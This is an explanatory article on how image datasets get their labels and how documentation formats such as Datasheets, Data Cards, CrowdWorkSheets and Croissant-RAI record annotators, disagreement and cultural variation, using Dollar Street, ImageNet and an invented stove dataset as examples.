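# Recording diversity and subjectivity in image datasets, and whether it makes models recognise objects from more cultures

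## How images get their labels, and what a single label leaves out

An image dataset is a collection of pictures, each with a label, which is a word or category that names what the picture shows. The people who supply or check the labels are called annotators. Computer-vision researchers train models to recognise objects using some of the pictures and test them on the rest. A model therefore learns what a stove or a bed is from the pictures that annotators accepted as showing one.

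Labels come from particular people in particular places, and several groups of researchers have urged dataset builders to record more than the label itself: who the annotators were, where they disagreed, and how much the same kind of object varies between countries and between rich and poor homes. *Bridging the Digital Divide* (Nwatu, Ignat and Mihalcea, 2023) includes this advice under the heading "Annotate diversity and subjectivity in datasets". The advice seems reasonable, but whether following it helps models recognise the belongings of people underrepresented in datasets depends on how images get their labels and how those labels are then used.

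### From a list of words to a labelled picture

ImageNet, a collection of about 14 million pictures that was for years the standard test of object recognition, was built in the usual way, as *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes. The builders took their categories from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. They found pictures for 21,841 of these categories and chose 1,000 for an annual contest. To get candidate pictures, they entered each category's synonyms into image search engines, sometimes with a broader word added ("whippet dog" as well as "whippet") and sometimes in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch or Italian. *Towards Fairer Datasets* (2019) puts the accuracy of image search engines at about 10%, so people had to sort the results.

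Annotators checked the candidate pictures on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each annotator saw a set of candidates with the category's definition and marked the pictures that contained the thing. Because annotators make mistakes and disagree, the dataset's builders collected several answers per picture and kept a picture only if a convincing majority said yes. The size of that majority depended on the category. For each category, at least ten annotators voted on a first sample, and the builders used those votes to estimate how likely a picture was to match the category at a given level of agreement. They then collected votes on each remaining picture until the estimate passed a threshold. A picture might need five annotators for "Burmese cat" but far fewer for "cat". In the contest data, each picture has one aggregated label, the single answer left after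 the builders combined the votes.

When a new group of people checked pictures from a sample of categories, they found that 99.7% were correct. But they checked only pictures that earlier annotators had voted to include. If a clay pot for cooling food had been a candidate for "refrigerator" and been voted out, the figure would not reflect it. The earlier annotators answered yes or no to a word that somebody else had picked, and nobody asked them what they would have called the object.

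Dataset builders keep so little partly because of cost. *Neglected Free Lunch* (2023) reran the annotation of ImageNet's 1.28 million training pictures with a budget for only one answer per picture, where the original procedure had ten, and even that cost $24,000. Builders also want annotators to agree. An earlier contest, PASCAL VOC, had a category "potted plant" that annotators found very hard to apply consistently. ImageNet's builders replaced it with the more concrete "flower pot", since annotators agree more when a category excludes the awkward cases.

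Some objects may be left out of a dataset before anyone searches for images. DeVries, Misra and colleagues (2019), in *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?*, point out that builders who start from English nouns have no category for a garment or household item that English has no word for. Even when a word has a translation, the two can bring up different images. The group searched the photo site Flickr with English nouns and with their Hindi translations, and got visibly different pictures.

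### How CLIP scores a picture against a phrase

A vision-language model learns from images and the text that happened to accompany them, without annotators voting on a label. The most relevant one here is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) describe training it on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet, and they count it an advantage that such text need not be a majority-vote "gold label".

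CLIP consists of two networks. One turns a picture into a long list of numbers, a vector, and the other does the same for a piece of text. Training ran on batches of 32,768 pairs. In each batch the procedure adjusted both networks so that a picture's vector pointed in nearly the same direction as the vector of its own text, and away from the vectors of the other texts. The measure of "same direction" is cosine similarity. For a picture vector u and a text vector v,

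score = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

where u · v means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products, and ‖u‖ is the length of u. Suppose each list had only two numbers. A picture at (3, 4) and a phrase at (4, 3) have a product of 24 and lengths of 5 each, so the score is 24/25, or 0.96. A phrase at (−4, 3) scores 0 against the same picture.

To name an object with CLIP, a researcher writes one phrase, or prompt, for each label on a list and picks the label whose prompt scores highest for the image. Radford and colleagues used "A photo of a" followed by the label, which raised accuracy on ImageNet by 1.3 percentage points over the label alone. The label alone works less well partly because a word can have several senses (ImageNet includes "crane" as both a machine and a bird) and partly because web images seldom come with one-word text.

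Real scores fall in a narrow range. LAION, a large web collection of captioned images, uses 0.30 as the cut-off for a relevant text, a value chosen after people judged examples. Nwatu and colleagues scored household photographs against their correct labels and got an average of about 0.25 from the smallest of the three CLIP versions they tried. A high score can also mislead. They found that CLIP gives a picture a fairly high score for "get water" if it shows a lake or a puddle, whether or not anyone is fetching water.

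CLIP was trained without aggregated labels, but testing it reintroduces labels. The tester chooses the candidate phrases, and the labels in the test dataset determine which phrase counts as correct.

### Dollar Street

Those household photographs come from Dollar Street, which Anna Rosling Rönnlund began at Gapminder, a Swedish foundation, to show how people live at different incomes. In *The Dollar Street Dataset*, Gaviria Rojas, Diamos and colleagues turned the project into a machine learning dataset of 38,479 photographs from 404 homes in 63 countries. It has 289 labels (Nwatu and colleagues count 291) and gives each home's monthly income, which ranges from $26.99 to $19,671. Coverage, meaning how much of a group's objects and places a dataset contains, is uneven. India has 4,704 photographs, while Canada has 45, all from one household.

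"Income" here means consumption per adult, adjusted for local prices and including food the family grows for itself. Families report the figure to the photographer. According to Gapminder's *How the Household's Incomes on Dollar Street are calculated*, the foundation corrects some figures that look wrong by examining the possessions in the photographs. The income recorded for those homes therefore depends partly on the pictures, which is a small flaw in any study of how pictures vary with income.

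Dollar Street's labelling runs in the opposite direction from ImageNet's. A photographer spends up to a day in a home with a list of things to find, and the family decides which of its belongings matches each item. TED's *What toothbrushes tell us about inequality* (2015) describes a woman in Malawi who held out her index finger when the photographer asked what she used to brush her teeth. Gapminder's *Dollar Street* page lists "household function" first among the tags that each photograph gets. The label is therefore the item on the photographer's list, named after the object a rich household would use. Photographs labelled "toilet paper" show rolls of paper, but also newspaper, leaves, grass and water. In *Culture Affordance Atlas*, a later study from the same group, Nwatu, Bai and colleagues (2025) found a clay pot and a cooler box under "refrigerator" and a straw mat under "bed".

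One family supplied a picture of grass as its toilet paper. An ImageNet annotator given that picture and the definition of toilet paper would almost certainly have said they didn't match. Neither is mistaken, but a model's score depends heavily on whose answer the tester adopts. If CLIP gives the picture a low score for "a photo of toilet paper", one can say that it failed to recognise the family's toilet paper or that it correctly recognised grass. Nwatu and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity in their own illustrations, on which they expect CLIP to do poorly. It affects every result that uses Dollar Street's original labels, because a low score there mixes objects that the model cannot recognise with objects that it might recognise well under another name.

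### Diversity, ambiguity and subjectivity

"Toilet paper" is a case of diversity within a label, where very different things share one name because they do the same job. Annotators need not disagree about any of the pictures, since everyone can see that the grass is grass, so collecting and keeping ten answers instead of one would add nothing. The pictures need a second word for the object, or at least a note that the label covers five materials.

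Label ambiguity arises when more than one label is correct for a picture, or when the edge of a category is unclear. Dollar Street may tag a photograph of a hand as both "hand palm" and "toothbrush" if it comes from a home where people clean their teeth with their hands, and both labels are correct. ImageNet's contest allowed one label per picture. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) had annotators relabel ImageNet pictures with a label for each distinct object, starting from about 14 candidate labels per picture. Asking several people to label the same picture is useful because a split vote is often the first sign that it has more than one correct label.

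When a label is subjective, the right answer depends on who is answering. Under "next big purchase", one Dollar Street household shows a couch and another shows a cow. An annotator can easily identify the cow, but neither a single annotator nor a majority can overrule the family about what it plans to buy.

Researchers have mostly dealt with such labels by deleting them. DeVries and colleagues, working with an earlier version of Dollar Street, dropped 18 of its 135 labels as abstract, including "most loved item". Nwatu and colleagues dropped 19. "Idols" and "things I wish I had" clearly belong on their list, but "latest furniture bought" has a factual answer, though only the family knows it, and "looking over the shoulder" is not really a matter of opinion. Deleting these labels is sensible for a test of object recognition, but it means that the 2023 paper's performance figures provide no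 evidence about subjectivity, and that the half of its recommendation concerning subjectivity is supported only by a handful of example photographs.

### The recommendation of 2023

Nwatu and colleagues end their paper with six recommendations. One, "Document training data", is that a model's creators should describe its data and the known biases in writing. Another, "Annotate diversity and subjectivity", is mostly about changing the labels themselves. Where very different things serve the same purpose, dataset builders should reconcile the differences and put the things in one inclusive category. Because people have many names for one object, builders might develop "flexible labels" that take account of the person who provided the picture. People from the groups pictured should also help with the labelling.

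The paper does not specify what a flexible label would look like. It could be a list of accepted names, a different name for each household, or a soft label, which stores proportions such as 70% "bowl" and 30% "basin". These would be built quite differently, and each would need a different method for scoring models.

The paper's evidence that one label can cover diverse objects is its photographs of "toilet paper" and one measurement. The researchers averaged CLIP's vectors for all photographs with the same label, country and income level, then found the ten most similar averages for each. The average for beds in poor Malawian homes, for instance, was close to the one for walls in rich French homes. Of the closest matches for objects in rich homes, 33% had a dissimilar label, compared with 47% for objects in poor homes. The researchers take this as a sign that objects under one label vary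 more in poor households. That may well be true, and the photographs suggest it, but the measurement is weak evidence because the difference could equally come from CLIP representing poor homes badly. The same paper reports that CLIP scores pictures from poorer homes lower.

Nwatu and colleagues take the rest of their support from other papers. On the variety of names, they cite *Identifying Visible Actions in Lifestyle Vlogs* (2019), by Ignat, Mihalcea and two others, which took its labels for actions in online videos from the accompanying speech. On categories, they cite *GeoDE* (2023), a dataset for which more than 4,500 people around the world uploaded photographs of objects. The organisers received too few photographs of stoves until they clarified that any electric, gas or induction cooking surface counted. Nwatu and colleagues attribute this to contributors not always thinking of their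 own appliance as a "stove". The episode shows that wording affects what enters a dataset, but the new wording is an odd model for inclusive labelling because, read literally, it leaves out wood and charcoal stoves.

On participation, they draw on *The Limits of Global Inclusion in AI Development* (2021), in which Alan Chan and three co-authors warn that taking part in data collection does not amount to representation while research labs dictate the categories. That supports giving the people depicted a say in the labels, but it is also a reason not to expect much from doing so. According to Alexandrine Royer's summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021), Chan and the co-authors hold that greater representation can achieve only a limited amount while structural inequalities remain.

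In 2023, Nwatu and colleagues made a reasoned proposal but did not relabel any pictures to see whether scores changed. They did this in 2025, with function labels such as "object used for sleeping". For the 2023 proposal to help the family with the grass, several things have to happen in turn.

First, somebody must record that "toilet paper" covers five materials and who decided that it does. Even careful dataset builders can miss this step. In the questionnaire in *Dollar Street Dataset NeurIPS 2022 Datasets and Benchmarks Track Submission Supplementary Materials* (2022), the answer to whether anyone had preprocessed, cleaned or labelled the data is "No", perhaps because Gapminder had tagged the pictures before the dataset's builders received them. Next, a person who trains or tests models has to read the record and change the data, by adding new labels or more photographs of leaves and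 newspaper. Finally, somebody must train the model again on the new material, because new labels on test pictures may raise CLIP's score without changing the model. CLIP was first trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the web, so 38,479 photographs would be a very small addition.

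## What the documentation formats ask dataset makers to record

Dataset documentation is a written or machine-readable record of how people made a dataset and what its limits are. Dataset makers can choose among several standard formats to record what a label such as "toilet paper" covers and who decided that. Researchers proposed five of the main formats between 2018 and 2024, all made up of questions or fields for the makers to fill in. These formats were not designed specifically for household objects, so someone documenting a thousand photographs of stoves has to work out where each piece of information belongs.

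### Who proposed the formats, and for which readers

The best-known format is probably the datasheet. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2020), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, took the idea from electronics, where a component comes with a sheet listing its operating characteristics and test results. They circulated a first draft in March 2018. They write for people who make datasets, who should read all the questions before collecting any data, and for people deciding whether to use a dataset. They also expect datasheets to be useful to policy makers and to the people who appear in the data.

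In the same year, *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (Bender and Friedman) proposed a format for documenting collections of text and speech. Bender and Friedman worried about developers who build a language system on one population's speech and then apply it to another's. The format calls for a full data statement to accompany the dataset and a summary of 60 to 100 words in every paper that uses the dataset. The third and current version, which McMillan-Major and Bender (2024) present in *A Guide for Creating and Documenting Language Datasets with Data Statements*, is addressed to regulators, buyers and members of affected communities as well as researchers. McMillan-Major and Bender think the format could serve other kinds of data if adjusted.

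Two more formats came from Google. *Data Cards* (Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson, 2022) offers a template covering 31 themes, based on 22 cards produced over 24 months with 12 teams at the company. The cards are meant for people who use a dataset or decide whether others may, including reviewers with no technical training. Another group at Google focused on annotators. *Whose Ground Truth?* (Denton, Díaz and colleagues, 2021) makes recommendations for anyone who hires annotators online. *CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) expands them into 25 questions for dataset developers, and the answers are also meant to inform later users.

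Unlike the other formats, Croissant is meant to be read by software as well as people. Developed by MLCommons, a consortium of companies and researchers, it describes a dataset in a file with a fixed structure, so that search engines can find the dataset and machine-learning tools can load it. *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (Jain, Akhtar and colleagues, 2024) describes an extension, Croissant-RAI, that adds 20 fields about collection, labelling, bias and limits. The fields are meant for dataset publishers to fill in, and compliance officers are among the intended readers. According to the Open Data Institute, more than 800,000 datasets on the sharing site Hugging Face have Croissant descriptions, but that figure covers the core format and does not show how many makers completed the extra fields. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS provides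 a *Croissant RAI Metadata Editor* that researchers can use to check for those fields before they submit a dataset.

The formats differ on automation. Gebru and colleagues do not want software to fill in datasheets, because they hope that answering the questions will make dataset makers think about what they are doing and perhaps change it. MLCommons' *Croissant RAI Specification* (2024) instead aims for a record that tools compile as far as possible while people work. Automation is better for recording file sizes and dates, but manual answers seem better for recording diversity and subjectivity, since a program can count the annotators but cannot detect that the instructions left out a kind of cooker some people use.

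### Questions about annotators

The datasheet format asks for little information about annotators. Gebru and colleagues ask who took part in collecting the data, such as students, crowdworkers or contractors, and what they were paid, but not where these people live or what they know. For that, they refer to the format for language datasets by Bender and Friedman, who ask for annotators' age, gender, race or ethnicity, native language, socioeconomic status and relevant training. Bender and Friedman argue that people's social position influences how they perceive what they are annotating, and they want the same details about whoever wrote the annotation guidelines. The other formats unfortunately don't ask about guideline writers, who may determine more labels than any annotator, for example by defining what counts as a stove.

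Pushkarna and colleagues provide boxes for the percentages of annotators by language, location and gender, and for annotators' training and cost. Díaz and colleagues also ask for summary statistics, as well as whether the makers have reason to believe that annotators' backgrounds affected their answers, and whether the annotators include members of the communities that a model will affect. They argue that annotators are not interchangeable. In one study they cite, people with ties to Chicago neighbourhoods and graduate students of social work labelled Twitter images from gang-involved young people. The two groups' labels differed significantly, although the students had been trained for the task.

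Díaz and colleagues write that even seemingly objective tasks have borderline cases that call for judgement. Recognising a stove seems objective, much like answering "is there a human face in an image?", which Denton and colleagues give as an example of a question with a correct answer and contrast with whether a piece of text is offensive. But deciding whether a charcoal burner counts as a stove takes judgement. The first item on the form from Díaz and colleagues asks for the subjective aspects of the task, and a dataset maker who had only ever cooked on gas could write "none" in good faith.

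### Questions about disagreement, place and income

The formats differ most in what they ask about disagreement. The datasheet has a general question about errors and noise, and another about whether the makers saved the "raw" data, which could include individual answers. But makers may skip the raw-data question if they report no preprocessing, cleaning or labelling. The builders of the Dollar Street dataset reported none, so they did not have to say whether anyone kept the families' own words for their belongings. The 2018 form of data statements has no item for disagreement.

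A data card has room for agreement scores and the makers' policy for settling conflicting answers. In CrowdWorkSheets, Díaz and colleagues ask for more detail, including whether the makers analysed patterns of disagreement, what they found, and how individual answers relate to the final labels. They suggest comparing social groups, because majority voting can erase a minority's view. They also note that annotators tend to assume that whoever set the task knows best, and so try to guess the answer that person wants instead of giving their own. Three people who doubt that a charcoal burner is a stove may therefore all tick "stove", and the record will show perfect agreement. No form can fix this afterwards.

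The formats ask less about the place and income of the people depicted than about the annotators. The datasheet gives geographic coverage as an example of representativeness and asks which subpopulations the dataset identifies, but makers can skip the subpopulation question if they answer no to "Does the dataset relate to people?" The makers of a collection of stove photos with nobody in the frame could easily answer no, though every stove belongs to a household with an income. Bender and Friedman's schema asks for the socioeconomic status of the speakers and, separately, of the annotators. It would suit Dollar Street's income figures well if "speaker" were replaced with "household". Data cards list geography, culture and socioeconomic status among the attributes a maker can tick, with space for counts of each.

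The MLCommons specification for Croissant includes an "Inclusion" use case, which mentions a field called dataCollectionDemographics for the people whom the data represents. However, the specification's list of fields does not contain it, and MLCommons describes the use case as one for later releases. For now, the closest field is the one for sensitive personal information.

| Format | Annotator demographics | Answers per image | Instructions given | Disagreement | Place and income of people depicted |
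|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheets | No; only who took part and their pay | No question | No question | Noise, and whether raw data survives | Geographic coverage and subpopulations; income not named |
| Data Statements (2018) | Age, gender, ethnicity, native language, socioeconomic status, training | No question | No question, but demographics of the guideline writers | No question | Time and place of speech; speakers' socioeconomic status |
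| Data Cards | Language, location, gender, expertise | Yes | Summary | Agreement scores and policy for settling conflicts | Both, as attributes to tick and count |
| CrowdWorkSheets | Summary statistics and their likely effect | No question | Exact text | Patterns, sources, and relation of individual answers to final labels | No question about the people depicted |
| Croissant-RAI | List of specifications | Yes | Within the description of the task | One text field | Only under sensitive personal information |

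None of the five forms includes a question about how much the objects under a single label vary. The closest thing is a theme in the data card template on typical and unusual examples, where a careful maker might show a gas hob next to a charcoal burner.

### Sony's answers for its FHIBE benchmark

Companies fill in these forms for real image datasets. *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Crowdwork Sheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025) answers all 25 CrowdWorkSheets questions for Sony's FHIBE dataset. FHIBE contains photographs of people's faces and bodies, taken with their consent, for testing how well computer-vision systems work on different groups.

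Sony's dataset makers list nearly every part of the task as subjective, including skin tone, hair type, weather, lighting, what people are doing with objects, and the outlines that annotators draw around bodies. They concede that two people will never draw the same outline and may differ even over eye colour. To make the task less subjective, Sony had the people in the photographs report their own demographic details, and had annotators label only visible physical features, not race or ethnicity. It also gave its contractors several example pictures for each option, covering a range of skin tones.

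Self-reporting resembles the Dollar Street method, in which the family decides which of its belongings is the toothbrush. Sony did not apply it to everything, since quality reviewers could change what people had reported about the scene or their use of an object. The example pictures work differently, by bringing annotators into agreement with whoever chose the examples. This is harmless for lighting but would not be for stoves. Annotators would count a charcoal burner as a stove if the examples included one, and would not if the examples showed only hobs. Either way, the finished labels would not record the dispute over charcoal.

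According to the sheet, Sony asked its contractors for annotators of varied age, pronouns and ancestry, then relaxed this to a "best effort" when the contractors could not always find them. To measure consistency, each contractor annotated the same 70 images three times. For labels such as hair type, Sony used the Jaccard coefficient, which is the number of answers two sets share divided by the number of different answers in both together. If one annotator picks "curly" and "short" and another picks "curly" and "long", the score is 1/3. Sony treated scores above 0.75 as generally acceptable. Agreement on outlines and other pixel-level work was near or above 90%. On attributes of the person and the image, it was above 80% within a contractor but 70% between contractors. If that 70% is also a Jaccard coefficient, it is below Sony's 0.75 threshold.

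Hutiri and Hoag take the lower figure to mean that these labels are noisier. They report that Sony discussed the results with the contractors and corrected the patterns of disagreement it observed. They answer "Not assessed" to the question of how individual answers relate to the released labels. A reader therefore learns that contractors differed on about three answers in ten, but not which photographs they differed over or whether annotators from one region saw something that others missed. This may not matter much for most of FHIBE's labels, but a dataset of household objects with the same answer would have lost the information that Nwatu and colleagues wanted builders to record.

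### Filling in Croissant for a thousand stoves

An invented example shows the limits of a form. Suppose a builder has 1,000 photographs that a search returned for "stove", and hires ten annotators, five in Canada and five in Kenya. Each annotator answers yes or no to "Does this picture show a stove?" for every photograph, which gives 10,000 answers. All ten say yes to the 880 photographs that show a gas, electric or wood stove. The other 120 show charcoal burners, and seven annotators say yes to all of these while three say no to all of them. Every photograph has a majority of yes answers, so the builder publishes all 1,000 with the aggregated label "stove". The relevant Croissant fields might then read as follows.

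| Croissant-RAI field | What the builder could enter |
|---|---|
| dataAnnotationProtocol | Annotators answered yes or no to "Does this picture show a stove?" They received no definition. |
| dataAnnotationPlatform | An online marketplace for paid tasks |
| annotationsPerItem | 10 |
| annotatorDemographics | Five annotators live in Canada and five in Kenya. |
| dataAnnotationAnalysis | Majority vote. Pairs of annotators gave the same answer 94.4% of the time. |
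| personalSensitiveInformation | Geography; socioeconomic status |
| dataLimitations | Few photographs from homes that cook on an open fire |

Everything in the table is true, and it is better documentation than many datasets have. The 94.4% deserves a second look, though. Ten annotators form 45 pairs. On a photograph that all ten accept, all 45 pairs agree. On a charcoal burner, the seven who say yes form 21 pairs and the three who say no form 3, so 24 pairs agree. The average over the whole dataset is

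(880 × 45 + 120 × 24) / (1,000 × 45) = 42,480 / 45,000 = 0.944.

If nobody had objected to charcoal and the same 360 "no" answers had been accidental, one in each of 360 photographs, 36 of the 45 pairs would agree on each of those photographs and the average would fall to 0.928. Careless mistakes would therefore produce a worse score than a consistent disagreement about what a stove is. A reader would conclude from either score that the labels were reliable.

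Because dataAnnotationAnalysis takes free text, the builder can record more than a percentage, for example "three annotators did not count charcoal burners as stoves". The field's definition mentions disagreement on each item and between social groups, in words close to those of Díaz and colleagues, and was partly based on their form. But the field cannot link that sentence to the 120 photographs or to the three people. A user who wants to remove the disputed pictures, or collect more like them, has to look through all 1,000. A user who reads that three annotators disagreed, and that five live in each country, will probably assume that the three are Canadians. In the example they could just as well be two Canadians and a Kenyan, and the completed form would be the same.

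Jain and colleagues' filled-in example has the same limit. It describes DICES-350, a set of chatbot conversations that annotators judged for safety, and reports a pool of 104 people, 57 women and 47 men, with further counts by age group and ethnicity. These demographics are unusually full, but they describe the pool as a whole, so a reader can't work out from them how many of the women found a particular conversation unsafe.

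### A record of the dataset and a record of each image

The MLCommons specification separates information about a whole dataset from information about one record, such as a single image or sentence, and allows facts about labelling at either level. In practice, the 20 fields describe the whole dataset. They are machine-readable in that a program can find the field called annotatorDemographics and check that it is not empty. But 19 of the 20 hold text (the other holds dates), so a program still has to interpret the text to find out what the dataset's builder meant.

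The core Croissant format can hold a record for each image. MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification* (2026) gives examples of a dataset with one record per image, and of a table of film ratings in which each row identifies its film by number. The stove answers would fit the second pattern. One table would have 10,000 rows, each with a photograph's number, an annotator's number and a yes or no. Another would have ten rows, giving each annotator's country. A user could then quickly find the 120 disputed photographs, see who disputed them, and turn each 7–3 vote into a soft label of 70% "stove".

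The Croissant file would not contain those answers, because it describes other files and how they join. If the builder discarded the answers after the vote, no later documentation can recover them. Data cards have a milder version of this problem. When a team at Google filled in a card for a dataset with age and gender labels on 100,000 outlined people, internal reviewers noticed that nearly 40% of the age labels were "unknown" and asked why. The team traced this to the small size of many figures in the pictures and added a section on box sizes to the card. Pushkarna and colleagues report no change to the labels.

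A training program can use annotator-level labels directly, but it does not use the paragraph about annotators. Denton and colleagues recommend releasing these labels together with the aggregated label.

Even 10,000 answers would not show why three people rejected the charcoal burners, or whether those people would have said "grill" if asked an open question. The answers also would not help with a case like the Dollar Street grass, where annotators agree about what they see. For that, the builder needs another column that names the thing shown in each image, such as "charcoal burner" or "grass", next to the label it came under. Any format that can describe a table could include this column, but filling it means paying somebody to look at every picture again.

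Publishing more about annotators also puts them at some risk of being identified. With five annotators per country, adding age, gender and ethnicity might be enough to identify one of them. Bender and Friedman suggest asking annotators' permission and giving ranges instead of exact values, and Díaz and colleagues urge extra care when a dataset includes such details. In the stove example, the builder could publish only each annotator's country, which would be enough to test whether opinion on charcoal differs by country.

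## How much dataset makers write down

A form with a field for annotators' home countries is of little use if dataset makers leave it blank. Several groups of researchers have gone through dataset papers and documentation pages to count how often makers fill in such fields. The most recent large count is *CroissantMiner* (Arda, Yavuz and colleagues, 2026), which went through the papers that introduced 602 datasets and noted which fields of a Croissant file their text could fill.

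### Annotators in 602 dataset papers

The sample covers images, text, audio, code, robotics and medical data, so the figures are not specific to image datasets. It also favours datasets that people often download from Hugging Face.

Arda and colleagues used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to fill in 30 Croissant fields for every paper, including the 20 Croissant-RAI fields. For 102 of the papers, 22 volunteers compared the model's entries with the text. At least three of them rated each entry as correct, partially correct or not correct, and the majority usually decided. The other 500 papers have only the model's entries. Only information in the paper counted, so dataset makers who described their annotators only on a website got no credit.

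The researchers set aside 88 of the 102 checked papers to test software that extracts such information. Of these 88 papers, 38 include some information about annotators' demographics and 53 include the number of annotations per item.

| What the authors documented | Of the 88 test papers | Of all 102 checked papers | Of the 500 unchecked papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limitations of the dataset | 85 | 95% | 90% |
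| How annotation worked | 82 | 93% | 85% |
| Analysis of the annotations, such as agreement | 61 | 67% | 43% |
| Annotations per item | 53 | 57% | 41% |
| Annotator demographics | 38 | 43% | 30% |
| Sensitive attributes, such as geography or income | 26 | 30% | 26% |

Nearly all the authors explained how they got their labels, but fewer than half wrote anything about who the annotators were. The rates are lower for the 500 unchecked papers, either because the model missed information or because the 102 papers the researchers chose by hand happened to be better documented.

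The standard for "documented" is low. For MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test for language models, the checked entry under annotator demographics is "Graduate and undergraduate students", which counts the same as the detailed breakdown Jain and colleagues gave for DICES-350. But an empty field isn't always an omission, because some makers label their data by machine and have no annotators to describe.

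The checkers compared the entries with the papers, not with what happened during annotation. If authors wrote that five people had looked at each image when only two had, an entry repeating that false claim would still count as correct.

The checkers often disagreed about the field for analysis of annotations, where the maker of a stove dataset would report a dispute over charcoal burners. Arda and colleagues measured agreement with Gwet's AC1, which corrects for chance, so 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. This field scored 0.45, among the lowest. The field for filling gaps in data scored 0.93, because hardly any authors mention the subject and checkers easily agree that something is absent. The checkers rated whether an entry was right, not just whether there was one, so the count of 61 papers may be more reliable than the 0.45 suggests. Still, if three people who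 read the same paper can't agree on what its authors reported about their annotations, later users of the dataset will probably struggle too. Arda and colleagues published every rating with a code for each checker, so readers can see where the votes split.

### Dataset cards on Hugging Face

People who upload a dataset to Hugging Face can describe it on a dataset card, a page with a suggested template that includes a part about annotation. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024) found that 7,433 of the 24,065 datasets on the site in March 2023 (30.9%) had a card that wasn't empty. A program searched each card for the titles of the template's five main sections and checked whether any text followed. All five sections had text in 86.0% of the cards for the 100 most downloaded datasets, compared with 7.9% of the cards for datasets with no downloads.

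Under this method, one sentence about annotators scores the same as two pages, so Yang and colleagues also counted words. In the 100 most popular cards, the section on social impact, biases and limitations made up 2.1% of the text. This is a share of words, not of cards, so Arda and colleagues misread the study when they cite it as showing that makers complete such sections less than 2% of the time.

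Datasets with cards accounted for 95.0% of all downloads. The owners of popular datasets have more reason to write a card, so this figure doesn't show that documentation attracts users. Downloads also don't measure how many people read the cards, because a programmer can load a dataset without opening its page.

For an earlier study, *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023), Lang Oreamuno, Khan and colleagues collected the dataset cards on Hugging Face in July 2022, when 1,925 of the site's 6,758 datasets had one. Two of the researchers read a random sample of 321 cards and compared each part with what the template asks for. They found information about the annotators in 12% of the cards and about the people who produced the source material in 18%. If the sample is typical, roughly 3% of all the datasets on the site had a card with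 any information about annotators.

That is far below the 43% for the checked papers in CroissantMiner, but the difference is not evidence that documentation improved after 2022. Lang Oreamuno and colleagues sampled cards by anyone who had uploaded a dataset, while Arda and colleagues mostly read research papers about popular datasets. Yang and colleagues found that popular datasets have fuller cards, so 43% is probably too high for datasets in general.

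### Vision datasets

*Behind the Labels* (Scorția, 2025), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, is an audit closer to object recognition. It took the 25 most cited papers at CVPR, a leading computer-vision conference, for each of three periods (the past 2, 5 and 15 years). It then picked the 20 most influential datasets used in each period's papers, 45 in all because some overlapped, and looked for 27 pieces of information about their annotation. On average, 29.6% of the applicable information was missing. The makers most often left out the total number of annotators (67% of cases), and they left out annotators' pay in 41%. About 36% of the information was missing for ImageNet and about 19% for COCO, a collection of everyday scenes.

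The share of absent information fell from 33.7% for the 15-year period to 26.2% for the most recent two years. COCO, which tops the list for the recent papers, dates from 2014, so researchers may have moved from poorly documented old datasets to better documented old ones. The fall therefore doesn't show that makers have become more careful.

Scorția's thesis matches the other audits in finding that dataset makers reveal little about annotators, but its percentages are rough. Scorția did not measure whether the people coding the papers agreed with one another. The thesis also gives two incompatible figures for how many makers reported agreement between annotators, 10 of 45 datasets in one place and 59% in another, and counting popular datasets more than once cannot fully explain the gap.

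Zhao, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, studied 135 image and text datasets whose makers presented them as diverse. They searched major conference papers up to September 2022 for abstracts that mentioned diversity or bias, and coded how each paper described its dataset, from the reasons for making it to its release and maintenance. Makers explicitly justified the need for diverse data in only 52.9% of cases. Zhao and colleagues cite Dollar Street as a good example because its makers defined diversity as geographic and collected photographs to match.

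Of the 135 datasets, 21 contained material that people had gone out and collected in the real world. For 13 of these, the makers did not give the place and time of collection or identify the collectors. This is surprising because the makers had advertised their data as diverse. Zhao and colleagues attribute the omissions partly to lack of space, since only 40 of the 135 papers were mainly about the dataset and most of the others also presented a new model or algorithm.

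They also found that makers did not discuss the drawbacks of their collection method in 74.8% of cases, while 95% of CroissantMiner papers stated limitations. These figures are not directly comparable, because a remark that a dataset is small would count as a limitation in Croissant but not as a drawback of the collection method. The two samples also contain different datasets from different years.

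In *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026), two people scored the public documentation of 16 well-known resources, five of which pair images with text. The makers of nine resources mentioned annotators, but none of the makers published annotators' attributes in a form that a user could inspect, such as the table of countries in the stove example.

### Guessing a country from a caption

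When dataset makers have not recorded where images come from, other researchers can try to work it out afterwards. *Where Do Images Come From?* (Basu, Bahl and colleagues, 2026) did this for Re-LAION (a cleaned version of LAION), DataComp1B and CC12M, three large collections of captioned web images. The researchers chose 20 common subjects, such as houses, kitchens, roads and flags, and took up to a million English captions for each subject from each collection.

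For a caption such as "old house in Cambridge", a language model picks out "Cambridge". A search of GeoNames, a database of place names, returns the matching places in Britain and the United States, and the model uses the caption and these candidates to choose a country. A caption with the word "house" may accompany a photograph of the family inside, so a separate program removes images that do not show the subject. The researchers trained that program on about 600 images per subject, each labelled by a majority vote of three annotators.

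They tested the method on 5,000 LAION captions that they had labelled by hand. When it named a country, it was right 91% of the time, and it found 93% of the countries they had labelled. It did about as well on Wikipedia sentences about ten countries with small economies, including Botswana, Yemen and Tuvalu.

The United States, Britain and Canada accounted for 48.0% of the captions that named a place. African countries accounted for 3.8% and South American countries for 1.8%. A country's share closely followed the size of its economy, with a rank correlation of 0.82, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

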